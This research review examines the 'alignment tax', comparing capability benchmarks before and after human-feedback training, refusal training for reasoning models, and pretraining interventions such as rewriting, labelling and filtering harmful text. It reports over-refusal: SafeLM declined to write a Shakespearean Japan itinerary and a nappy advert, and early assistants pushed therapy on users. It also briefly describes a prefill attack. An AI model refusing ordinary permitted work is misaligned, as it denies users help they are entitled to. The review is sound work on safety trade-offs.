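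Suppose a base model scores 50 without examples in the prompt and 60 with them, and the assistant made from it scores 58 and 60. The performance tax is then −8 without examples and zero with them. The −8 matters to ordinary users, who type a question and expect an answer. The zero is closer to a measure of what the model can do for someone who knows how to prompt it.

Other results are consistent with this. In the 2021 experiment, a prompt improved the large models' code without changing their parameters, so the models must already have been able to write the better code. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 also shrank when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time without those examples and 71% of the time with them.

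OpenAI later compared a much stronger model before and after human-feedback training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams and the trained model 74.0%, with gains on some exams and losses on others. This tax of −0.3 points is best read as no change. AE Studio called GPT-4 far more useful than its base model, and it surely was, but the exam scores suggest that it learned little from the training that would help it pass an exam.

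Elicitation may not be the full explanation. Equal average scores can hide a gain and a loss that cancel out. For example, training might teach a model something new while making it worse at learning from examples, and OpenAI did find that human feedback alone hurt scores, particularly when the prompt contained examples. The programming result also fits a little poorly with elicitation. If training only made the base model's occasional correct answers more common, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts, but it still hadn't after a hundred. The prompted model's slightly better performance is still good evidence that the ability was there, but bringing it out took the right context, not just more attempts.

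Bai and colleagues considered whether human feedback teaches new skills or focuses the model on behaviour it already had, a question they called "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". They suggested judging success by whether a model does as well from a plain question as an unaligned model does with examples, because a model that really follows instructions should need only an explanation. Their models were very far from meeting this standard. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, training closed slightly less than half the gap.

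So elicitation makes the bonus smaller, but the bonus is still useful. The main consequence for the negative tax claim is that a developer who doesn't care about harm can get the same benefit by training a model only to be helpful.

### What happened to calibration

Exam scores measure only whether the answers are right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made it less so.

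The drop in calibration is an odd alignment tax, because calibration is arguably part of alignment. Askell and colleagues listed it in their definition of honesty. The same training that worsened GPT-4's calibration improved its score on TruthfulQA, another measure of honesty. Accuracy scores alone would not show the drop in calibration.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes poor calibration as a general effect of instruction training and human feedback, which can appear even when accuracy rises. One suggested cause is the conversational format, since assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Another is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

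Human-feedback training doesn't always raise accuracy, either. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) includes a comparison of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after ordinary human-feedback training. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 53.7% to 46.8%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 42.9 points to 51.2.

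### What avoiding harm cost

Helpfulness and harmlessness are separate aims, and only one of the three early projects trained for harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT usually followed the user's instructions even when that could cause harm. When told to be biased, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3. InstructGPT is therefore close to a helpful-only model, and its taxes and gains come from making a model helpful.

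Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and picked the worse reply. The team could therefore train a helpful-only model alongside the one trained for both.

When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred the helpful-only model to the one also trained to avoid harm. Measured against this baseline, which isolates the effect of harm avoidance, the alignment tax was positive, even though the same paper announced an alignment bonus. The harm-avoidance training did have a benefit, since the helpful-only model was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. Bai and colleagues expected a real tension between helpfulness and harm avoidance, and thought that caution "may cut into model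 performance on the margin".

One result, however, favored the helpful-and-harmless model. Anthropic hired professional writers to write good assistant replies, and crowdworkers compared these with replies from each model. They preferred the helpful-and-harmless model to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. The team noted that this was inconsistent with its other rankings and suspected that the writers' prompts, many of them easy, were unlike the conversations in the main test. A five-point difference on unusual prompts is weak evidence for a bonus from harmlessness.

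Some of the tax came from how the team gathered its data. Crowdworkers marked the worse reply to a provocation, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent answer would look like. A reply like "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Earlier versions went further and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on more requests for ordinary help partly fixed this. Bai and colleagues wanted future models to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. Such a model might lose less helpfulness, or even gain some.

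The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank with size, at least in the preference models, which score replies during training. Making harmlessness count ten times as much lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter preference model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. A larger model can presumably tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one more reliably. This is a reason to expect a low alignment tax in stronger models, but not a negative one, because a model that perfectly separated the two kinds of request would lose nothing on the ordinary ones but wouldn't obviously gain anything either.

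These comparisons measure only how helpful people found the replies. The entire bonus on the benchmarks could have come from the helpfulness half of the training.

### Reasoning models paid for safety

Safety training for reasoning models shows more directly how much ability a model loses when it is trained to avoid harm. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a model that already reasoned this way, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of responding to harmful questions. One data set, DirectRefusal, pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long chains of thought. The table below shows average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and its last column shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

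| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then safety training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then safety training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Measured against the reasoning model, the tax was 7 points for SafeChain and 31 for DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. The SafeChain loss is less certain because one of the three tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so the model's drop from 40% to 30% on it amounts to three questions. The DirectRefusal loss is too large for that to matter, and two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points each on GPQA, the science test.

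Even here, the choice of baseline could reverse the sign of the tax. The SafeChain model scores almost 16 points higher than the ordinary assistant, so someone who used that assistant as the baseline could report a large negative tax. But the gain would come from the reasoning training, and the model also gives harmful answers nearly twice as often as the assistant.

It is less clear that the safety content of the training data caused the loss. DirectRefusal contains a thousand examples of thinking briefly and stopping, which is a bad habit for a model that solves problems by thinking at length. Training on a thousand harmless questions with equally short thoughts might have done similar damage. That control is missing, and a similar one is missing for the machine-written text that Tice and colleagues added in pretraining.

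Safety data written by a different model may also be part of the problem. SafeChain's text came from a relative of DeepSeek-R1, and a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on it, while s1.1-32B lost 7. Huang and colleagues guessed that text resembling a model's own does it less harm, though they noted that the DeepSeek model's safety also improved less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the idea by rewriting safety data to match the model being trained. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than with ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 21.2% better than with ordinary training on another data set, R1-ACT, and safety was maintained. Because the comparison is with models already damaged by ordinary safety training, these gains show a smaller tax, not a negative one.

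The finding may help explain the 2022 results. Bai and colleagues mentioned that their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the largest models were learning from text like their own and the small ones were not. Some of the apparent effect of size may have come from this mismatch. Large models clearly can still have a tax, since the reasoning models had one at 32 billion parameters, well above the size at which Anthropic's tax disappeared.

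The one claimed gain in this area comes from the SafeChain paper, which, according to Huang and colleagues, reported that training on SafeChain made models safer and also raised some reasoning scores. Huang's team found losses on all three tests and presented this as a contradiction. Their experiment was not an exact replication, because they used a subset of 1,000 examples and a different main model. A gain from SafeChain may therefore be possible for some models, but it isn't reliable.

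### The sign can differ between tasks in one model

A single average can conceal large differences. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings. The method was direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The baseline was the same model after it had learned to imitate good answers, so it was already an assistant of sorts. Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds and tested three tasks:

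- Extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%.
- Writing a structured request to a software tool fell from 98.8% to 95.2%.
- Routing, which means sorting a query into one of five categories, fell from 93.8% to 63.6%.

The routing model sometimes invented categories, such as one for a particular quarter's revenues, but more often chose a wrong one from the list. Most of the training pairs rewarded long analytical answers, whereas a router has to reply with a single label. Yuan suspects that this mismatch caused the drop in accuracy but notes that three tasks are too few to establish this. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% depending on the random seed, so a researcher who ran the training only once could have reported a tax as low as 17 points or as high as 45.

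Yuan's scoring method also affected the results. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 62% under a strict comparison because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Counting such answers as correct raised accuracy to 99%. Elicitation can create the opposite illusion, in which an aligned model seems to gain ability because it has learned to put its answers in the form the test expects.

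Yuan's study is good evidence that preference training can damage some skills while leaving others intact. Because none of its training data was about safety, it provides no evidence on whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it less capable.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found that stronger alignment raised some benchmark scores and lowered others. Its method has an adjustable alignment strength. Increasing it from 0 to 2 on Llama 3.1 8B raised TruthfulQA from 54.3 to 61.1, left the general-knowledge test MMLU almost unchanged (59.8 and 60.0), and lowered GSM8K from 57.0 to 54.7. On Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA rose by 4.7 points while GSM8K fell by almost 17.

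Leike proposed counting the tax one capability at a time, and by that count it is negative on TruthfulQA for both models. But the paper attributes that gain to a reward for being helpful, honest and harmless, and a test of truthfulness is partly a test of honesty, so the improvement mostly shows that the alignment training worked. The maths scores, which fell, are a better guide to how the training affected the models' other abilities.

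## Do pretraining safety interventions raise capability scores?

Pretraining safety interventions mostly leave capability scores about unchanged. In the main experiments, the safer model's average benchmark score ranges from about one point above its baseline to about four points below. The one-point gain comes from comparing two kinds of safety data, so it doesn't show that using safety data raises scores compared with using none.

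Researchers have rewritten, labelled or removed harmful text in pretraining data, and have added text about well-behaved AIs. These experiments test the claim of a negative alignment tax more directly than experiments with human-feedback training do. Researchers usually train the models from scratch on different text, so the models can differ in what they learn, not just in how readily they use it.

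### Rewriting harmful text

For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, maths and machine-written text. Classifiers gave each document a harm score from 0 to 5. The team kept documents that scored 0 and had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, adding context about why the material is harmful. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The team turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into short articles on ethics. It also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

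All the models then went through similar post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards refused almost every harmful request. To test how durable the refusals were, the team trained the models a little further on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested them again. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests, alongside its average score on nine standard tests.

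| Training text | Complied with harmful requests | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 for harm | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Ethics articles also added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Warning tags also added | 8.4% | not reported |

Maini and colleagues claim no loss of performance, and the published scores support that. But the paper's main safety result, a fall in compliance from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from a model with no benchmark score. The safest model with a benchmark score complied 20.0% of the time. Its alignment tax relative to training on the original corpus is −0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

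Rewriting without the refusals and ethics articles did better, with a tax of −0.7. More than half of that gain came from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The score there rose from 57.5% to 61.2%. The score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.0%. Some of the other tests are of little use for comparing models of this size. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, all four models scored between 18.8% and 20.9%, and guessing would score 20%.

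There was also little room for a large change in either direction. FineWeb-Edu, the main source of web pages in the baseline corpus, contains pages already selected for educational value, although the paper calls the corpus "raw data". Most web documents also scored 0 for harm, so the interventions left most of the text alone. The original corpus is therefore a fairly good quality-matched baseline for the model trained only on safe documents, but a worse one for the models trained on rewritten text, because machine-written text might help a model whatever its subject. Rewriting some harmless documents in the same formats could have tested this.

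Maini and colleagues argue that training only on safe text "risks significant loss of factual coverage", which rewriting avoids, but their scores don't support this. The safe-only model's average was 0.1 points below the baseline's, and its TriviaQA score of 34.6% was higher than that of either model trained with rewritten text. The better argument for rewriting is that removing harmful text without doing anything else made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never seen such material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it.

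### Where the one-point gain comes from

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same model size, the same 600 billion tokens and the same interventions, but varied when the interventions began. One model got the rewritten text and refusals from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

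| Test | From the start | After 20% | After 60% | Safe text only | Gain from the start over safe text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | +6.7 |
| GSM8K | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 | +2.5 |
| PIQA | 76.6 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.1 | +1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.9 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 42.8 | −0.2 |
| Winogrande | 58.8 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 | −0.6 |
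| CommonsenseQA | 19.7 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 21.6 | −1.9 |
| Average | 37.2 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 | +1.1 |

Sam and colleagues describe earlier interventions as "mildly beneficial on average", which is the closest any of these papers comes to claiming a negative tax. The whole gain comes from TriviaQA and GSM8K, which rose by a combined 9.2 points. The other five tests had a net change of −1.2 points and are best read as unchanged, since the largest fall among them was on CommonsenseQA, where every model is close to guessing.

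The gains on GSM8K and TriviaQA could still be real. GSM8K scores rise steadily the earlier the interventions begin, and TriviaQA scores nearly follow the same pattern, as expected if the modified text helps. In the earlier experiment, however, the full set of rewritten documents, refusals and ethics articles lowered TriviaQA scores from 34.6% to 33.3% and GSM8K scores from 5.7% to 4.7%, compared with using only safe text.

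The TriviaQA scores are also odd because they are between 33% and 35% in *Safety Pretraining* but between 6% and 13% here, although the models and data are nearly the same. The most likely explanation is that the two papers ran the test differently. If the later version gave the models less guidance on answer format, a model could gain several points by learning to respond to questions with short answers. The modified corpus contains a lot of dialogue, which might teach this. If this guess is right, the gain is another case of elicitation.

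Random variation is a third possibility. The paper repeats its safety tests with five random seeds, but these change only how the model samples its answers, so they don't measure how much a second pretraining run would differ.

Sam and colleagues credit the gain to efficient learning from high-quality synthetic text, and cite earlier work on rewriting web pages to make training more efficient. If they are right, the safety content may have contributed nothing. The experiment doesn't test this, because none of the four models was trained on neutral rewritten text. The gain is evidence that rewriting harmful text leaves a model more capable than removing it does. But because no model was trained on the original, unfiltered corpus, the gain doesn't show whether either is better than leaving the text alone.

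Developers have a fairly strong case for choosing rewriting over training only on safe text, because the latter also produced the least safe base model under standard decoding (the usual way of generating an answer). But the most capable model, which had the interventions from the start of training, wasn't the safest under standard decoding. The safest base models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training, and their average capability scores were 0.5 and 1.6 points lower, respectively.

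### Costs outside the average

A benchmark average doesn't show whether an assistant will answer an ordinary request. Maini and colleagues mention a modest amount of over-refusal in their introduction, but they found none in their own test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. Li and colleagues later tested the released model, SafeLM, and found a good deal of over-refusal. The model declined to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, partly because it said the style was not "culturally appropriate", and it also refused to write an advertisement for nappies.

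On 300 everyday requests, SafeLM was helpful 88.7% of the time, against 93.7% for a standard model that Li and colleagues had trained. The gap was wider on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as "use no commas": SafeLM scored 13.1% and the standard model 27.4%. Li's team attributes this gap to over-refusal, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because the two models had different post-training data and a five-point difference in helpfulness seems too small to account for a halved score. SafeLM did better on general knowledge, with 51.7% against 47.6%, but it had trained on six times as many tokens.

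The warning tags also add computation when the model writes answers. Maini's team designed them to work with SafeBeam, a decoding method that keeps several candidate answers going at once and drops the half most likely to produce the tag next. Sam and colleagues ran it with ten candidates, which takes at least ten times the computation of writing a single answer, so the tax is at least 900% by Leike's conversion. Developers can leave SafeBeam off, but Li and colleagues describe the tags as substantially less effective without it.

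Rewriting the text also takes computing power. A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes two calculations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ calculations, and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹. The rewriting added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to train one model. The share would be far smaller for a large model, and other developers can reuse the published text.

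### Labelling the text

Li and colleagues inserted a safety label after every stretch of up to about 100 words. The text ended after an unsafe label, so the model learned to stop when it detected harmful content in its own output. The main models, with and without labels, had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

The safety gain was large. In one attack, the attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer and leaves the model to finish it. The unlabelled model finished it 64% of the time, and the labelled model 7.5%.

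Capability scores hardly changed. The average over six tests of knowledge and common sense fell from 47.6% to 46.8%, an alignment tax of 0.8 points, while IFEval rose by 0.7 points. The labelled model was also helpful on 96.0% of the everyday requests, against 93.7%, a difference of only seven requests out of 300. Li's team calls the two models comparable, which seems right. Comparison with a model trained on equally frequent labels about something else, such as the topic of each passage, would show whether the small loss comes from the safety content or from interrupting the text.

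### Adding text about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues report the clearest capability loss, although their safety data worked well. Each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Adding the data to the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions from sources for which the team had written no training text.

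Those figures are for base models, whereas the capability scores are for the same models after post-training. When the post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the misaligned share was 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model with added text. The baseline averaged 0.49 on seven capability tests, and a model trained on data with most discussion of AI filtered out averaged 0.48. The table shows the averages for models with added text, including a set trained on text about AIs that behave badly.

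| When the team added the text | Well-behaved AIs | Misbehaving AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| In midtraining only | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The paper calls this a "minimal safety tax" of 2 to 4 percentage points. Its explanation is that the DCLM corpus had been tuned on some of the same tests, so adding any new text would disturb that tuning. The individual scores fit this explanation. The model with well-behaved AIs throughout lost 29 points in total on the four tests used for tuning (MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA) and only 3 on the other three. This support is weaker than it looks, because scores on at least two of the other three were unlikely to change much. Every model in the table scored around 10% on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and IFEval probably depends mostly on post-training, which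 was identical for all of them.

The models trained on text about misbehaving AIs are a better comparison. When the team added that text throughout training, the average score still fell by about 3 points, so most of the loss seems to come from adding this kind of machine-written text, however the AIs in it behave. Text about well-behaved AIs lowers the average by about one more point, and this gap is about the same at all three stages. Measured against the models trained on misbehaviour, the alignment tax is positive but small.

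Even that point may be noise, since Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, at about $35,000 a model. They also mention that the models with text added throughout saw their data in a different order, which could shift scores. Some of the variation is clearly hard to explain by content, since adding the same kind of text to the filtered corpus gave GSM8K scores of 24%, 34% or 36% depending on the stage at which it was added.

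The PIQA scores suggest that lost knowledge does not explain all of the loss. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, so guessing scores 50%. The baseline scored 66%, and the two models with text added throughout scored 54% and 55%. Maini's models, a quarter of the size, scored between 75% and 77%. The larger models can hardly have learned less about everyday objects, so their low scores probably reflect how the question was presented to them after post-training.

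A developer can also avoid about half of the capability loss by adding the synthetic text only at the very end. With the helpful, honest and harmless instruction, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action about 9% of the time whether the text was added at the end or throughout. Adding it at the end lowered capability by about 2 points instead of 4 and used about a tenth as much text.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

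The other approach is to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* did this for biological threats in 6.9-billion-parameter models. On WMDP-Bio, a test of related knowledge, the filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options. They remained well below the baseline even after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject.

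*Deep Ignorance* measured general ability with MMLU, PIQA, Lambada and HellaSwag, and found "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities". According to a summary on the website of EleutherAI, which led the work, the stricter filter slightly lowered MMLU scores, while scores on other general tests sometimes improved. The researchers present the improvements as a sign that filtering does little damage, and don't claim that it makes models more capable. They were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the documents had so little effect. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

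The qualifier "non-bio" matters because the filter also removes harmless biology that a biologist might need. To limit this loss, a developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing information, since the *Deep Ignorance* models could still use much of it when it was in the prompt. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could also train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

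Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on text that had passed a harm classifier. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. This makes the comparison cleaner than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models saw some text twice. The paper gives the model's size only as "medium" and doesn't state the number of tokens.

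The filter lowered the score on dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Maths scores fell at some filter settings and rose at others. A team that published only one of the better settings could have reported a negative tax on maths, but Chen and colleagues treat the variation as noise and claim only that useful abilities survive.

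Their result is weaker evidence about thorough filtering, because two-thirds of the measured dangerous knowledge remained. *Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence, since its filters reduced the model's score to near chance on one version of the test and did little harm to its performance elsewhere.

There is little evidence from larger models. Apart from Anthropic's model of unstated size, the biggest in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. Reports on newer models can describe safety filtering without testing its effect on capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and personal data as safety steps, but its account of the filtering doesn't compare the model with one trained without those steps.

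### Which comparisons could reveal a negative tax?

The table sorts the results by how close each baseline is to being quality-matched, meaning that its training data are just as good but have no safety aim.

| Baseline | Result | Tax in points | Could a gain be credited to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same curated corpus with nothing removed | Chen and colleagues | about 0 | Largely, unless the filter also caught poor text |
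| The same curated corpus with nothing removed | *Deep Ignorance* | about 0, varying by test | Largely, with the same proviso |
| The same curated corpus with nothing removed | Maini and colleagues, safe text only | +0.1 | Largely, with the same proviso |
| The same source text without labels | Li and colleagues | +0.8 | Largely, though other labels might do the same |
| Text in the same formats about misbehaving AIs | Tice and colleagues | about +1 | Largely, though the baseline text isn't neutral |
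| The same curated corpus with nothing added | Tice and colleagues | +2 to +4 | No, any added text might have the same effect |
| The same curated corpus with nothing rewritten | Maini and colleagues, rewriting only | −0.7 | No, neutral rewriting might do as well |
| Safe text only | Sam and colleagues | −1.1 | No, the baseline is itself a safety intervention |
| Another team's model with a sixth of the training tokens | Li and colleagues, testing SafeLM | −4.2 | No, the extra training could explain it |

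Average capability scores rose only in comparisons that couldn't show whether the safety intervention was the cause. There was no clear gain in the comparisons that could isolate its effect. This is fairly good evidence against a large negative alignment tax from these methods at these model sizes. A gain of a point or less is still possible, but detecting it would take repeated pretraining runs.

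## Do quality filtering and safety filtering have the same effects?

Quality filtering and safety filtering have different effects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested each kind of filter on the same web corpus. Quality filtering raised benchmark scores but didn't make the models' output less toxic. Toxicity filtering made the output less toxic but lowered benchmark scores. A developer who uses both may get a model that is safer and more capable, with the safety coming from the toxicity filter and the capability from the quality filter.

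### How a quality filter works

Most pretraining text starts as a crawl of the web, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers typically clean it in three steps:

1. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same page.
2. Simple rules remove pages that probably contain no usable prose, such as those with very short sentences, little punctuation or a lot of repetition.
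3. A classifier scores the remaining pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text, and the developer keeps the pages on the right side of a cutoff.

What counts as quality depends on the examples used to train the filter. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. For DCLM, the corpus that Tice and colleagues started from, the examples came from instruction-following data and popular answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and the filter kept roughly the top tenth of pages. For its PaLM model, Google used a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

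A well-written page can get a low quality score. Longpre and colleagues found that the PaLM classifier gave low scores to computer code, academic papers and biomedical articles, presumably because they don't read like an encyclopedia or a novel.

### How a safety filter works

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three common methods of filtering harmful text from training data. A developer can block a list of web addresses, as the developers of FineWeb and Llama 3 did. This removes many pornographic sites but misses abuse on ordinary ones. A developer can also remove every page that contains a word from a blocklist, as Google did for its C4 corpus, but this can't distinguish pornography from sexual health advice. The third method is to use a classifier that scores each page for harm.

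Longpre's team used Perspective API, a tool trained on comments from online forums. It gives text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be profane, insulting or threatening. The cutoffs recommended in its documentation range from 0.3 to 0.9. On C4, a cutoff of 0.9 removes 5% of the text and a cutoff of 0.3 removes 39%.

Newer filters often use language models, which can consider context but make strange mistakes. When Maini and colleagues tested models for scoring harm from 0 to 5, one gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for small children, citing "illegal activity". The team chose two better classifiers and used the higher score. Together, they flagged 95% of the text that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, but they also flagged more harmless pages.

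Anthropic's best classifier for harmful text was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful text that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct.) Running that model over a whole pretraining corpus would have been too expensive, so the company used a small model that scored 0.94.

### Where the two filters disagree

The table gives some made-up but typical cases.

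| Page | Quality filter | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic spam stuffed with search terms | Removes it | Removes it |
| An automatically generated product listing | Removes it | Keeps it |
| A novel with violent, abusive dialogue | Keeps it, if the examples included books | Removes it, if it targets toxic language |
| A clear explanation of how to make a pathogen more infectious | Keeps it, if the examples were educational | Removes it, if it targets dangerous biology |

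The conditions in the table matter. The PaLM classifier might reject a research paper on pathogens, but only because the paper is unlike Wikipedia, and the classifier would reject a paper on photosynthesis for the same reason. Perspective API would probably keep the pathogen paper because it contains no insults.

Safety filters also differ in how they treat pages that discuss harm without promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) calls these pages "topical" and reserves "toxic" for pages with harmful intent. A guide to preventing suicide is topical, and a page that romanticises suicide is toxic. The paper estimates that 2.1–4.1% of pages in common web corpora are toxic and 3.4–10.6% are topical. A filter that removes every page on a harmful subject could therefore easily discard more useful text than harmful text. But the distinction is hard to automate,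 and the paper's classifiers had trouble with news articles that quote hateful statements to report them.

### What happened when researchers tried both

Longpre's team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 made without its original word-list filter, and on the Pile, another large corpus. They then trained each model further on the test tasks. The table shows the C4 results as percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4. Toxic output is averaged over three sets of prompts.

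| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, lightest | 91% | +2.5 | +7.3 |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7 | +9.6 |
| Toxicity, light | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 |

The team did not replace the text it removed, so some of the loss from toxicity filtering may come from having less data. But that can't explain the difference between the filters, because the medium quality and toxicity filters each removed about a quarter of the text, and question answering improved with the quality filter and got worse with the toxicity filter. Compared with the unfiltered model, toxicity filtering had a positive alignment tax. Quality filtering improved performance, as a negative tax claim requires, but it didn't make the models safer.

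It is less certain that quality filtering made the models *more* toxic. The paper has two sets of toxicity scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4 that don't match. The increase is 7–11% measured against one set and roughly 3–6% against the other. Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output by almost 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high-quality text caused the increase. Each model was trained only once, so the safest conclusion is that quality filtering did not reduce toxicity.

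Books offer a partial explanation. In the Pile, they scored well for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Leaving them out lowered toxic output by 6%, while leaving out Wikipedia, which is well written and polite, raised it by 4%.

Later experiments, including *Deep Ignorance*, have mostly found smaller losses from safety filtering, probably because the filters removed less text or the researchers replaced what they removed. When Longpre's team removed only 5% of C4, question-answering performance fell by 0.7%, which could easily be noise.

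### How much harmful text survives a quality filter?

A quality filter can remove a lot of harmful text and still leave a corpus with a higher proportion of it. What matters is whether harmful text is more or less likely to survive than other text:

harmful share after = harmful share before × (survival rate of harmful text ÷ survival rate of all text)

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured both survival rates on samples from Common Crawl. They built two quality classifiers of the type used for GPT-3, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. They then checked what happened to sentences that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful.

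The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, so the harmful share rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (93.5% in the paper's text), so that share rose by 6–10%. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that "quality is not a proxy of safety".

Their results fit those of Longpre's team, who used a similar classifier. But the sentences all mentioned a person by name, and the word lists and toxicity classifiers that flagged them make many mistakes. The study also doesn't test a classifier trained on educational ratings, like FineWeb-Edu's. Such a classifier might well remove more abuse.

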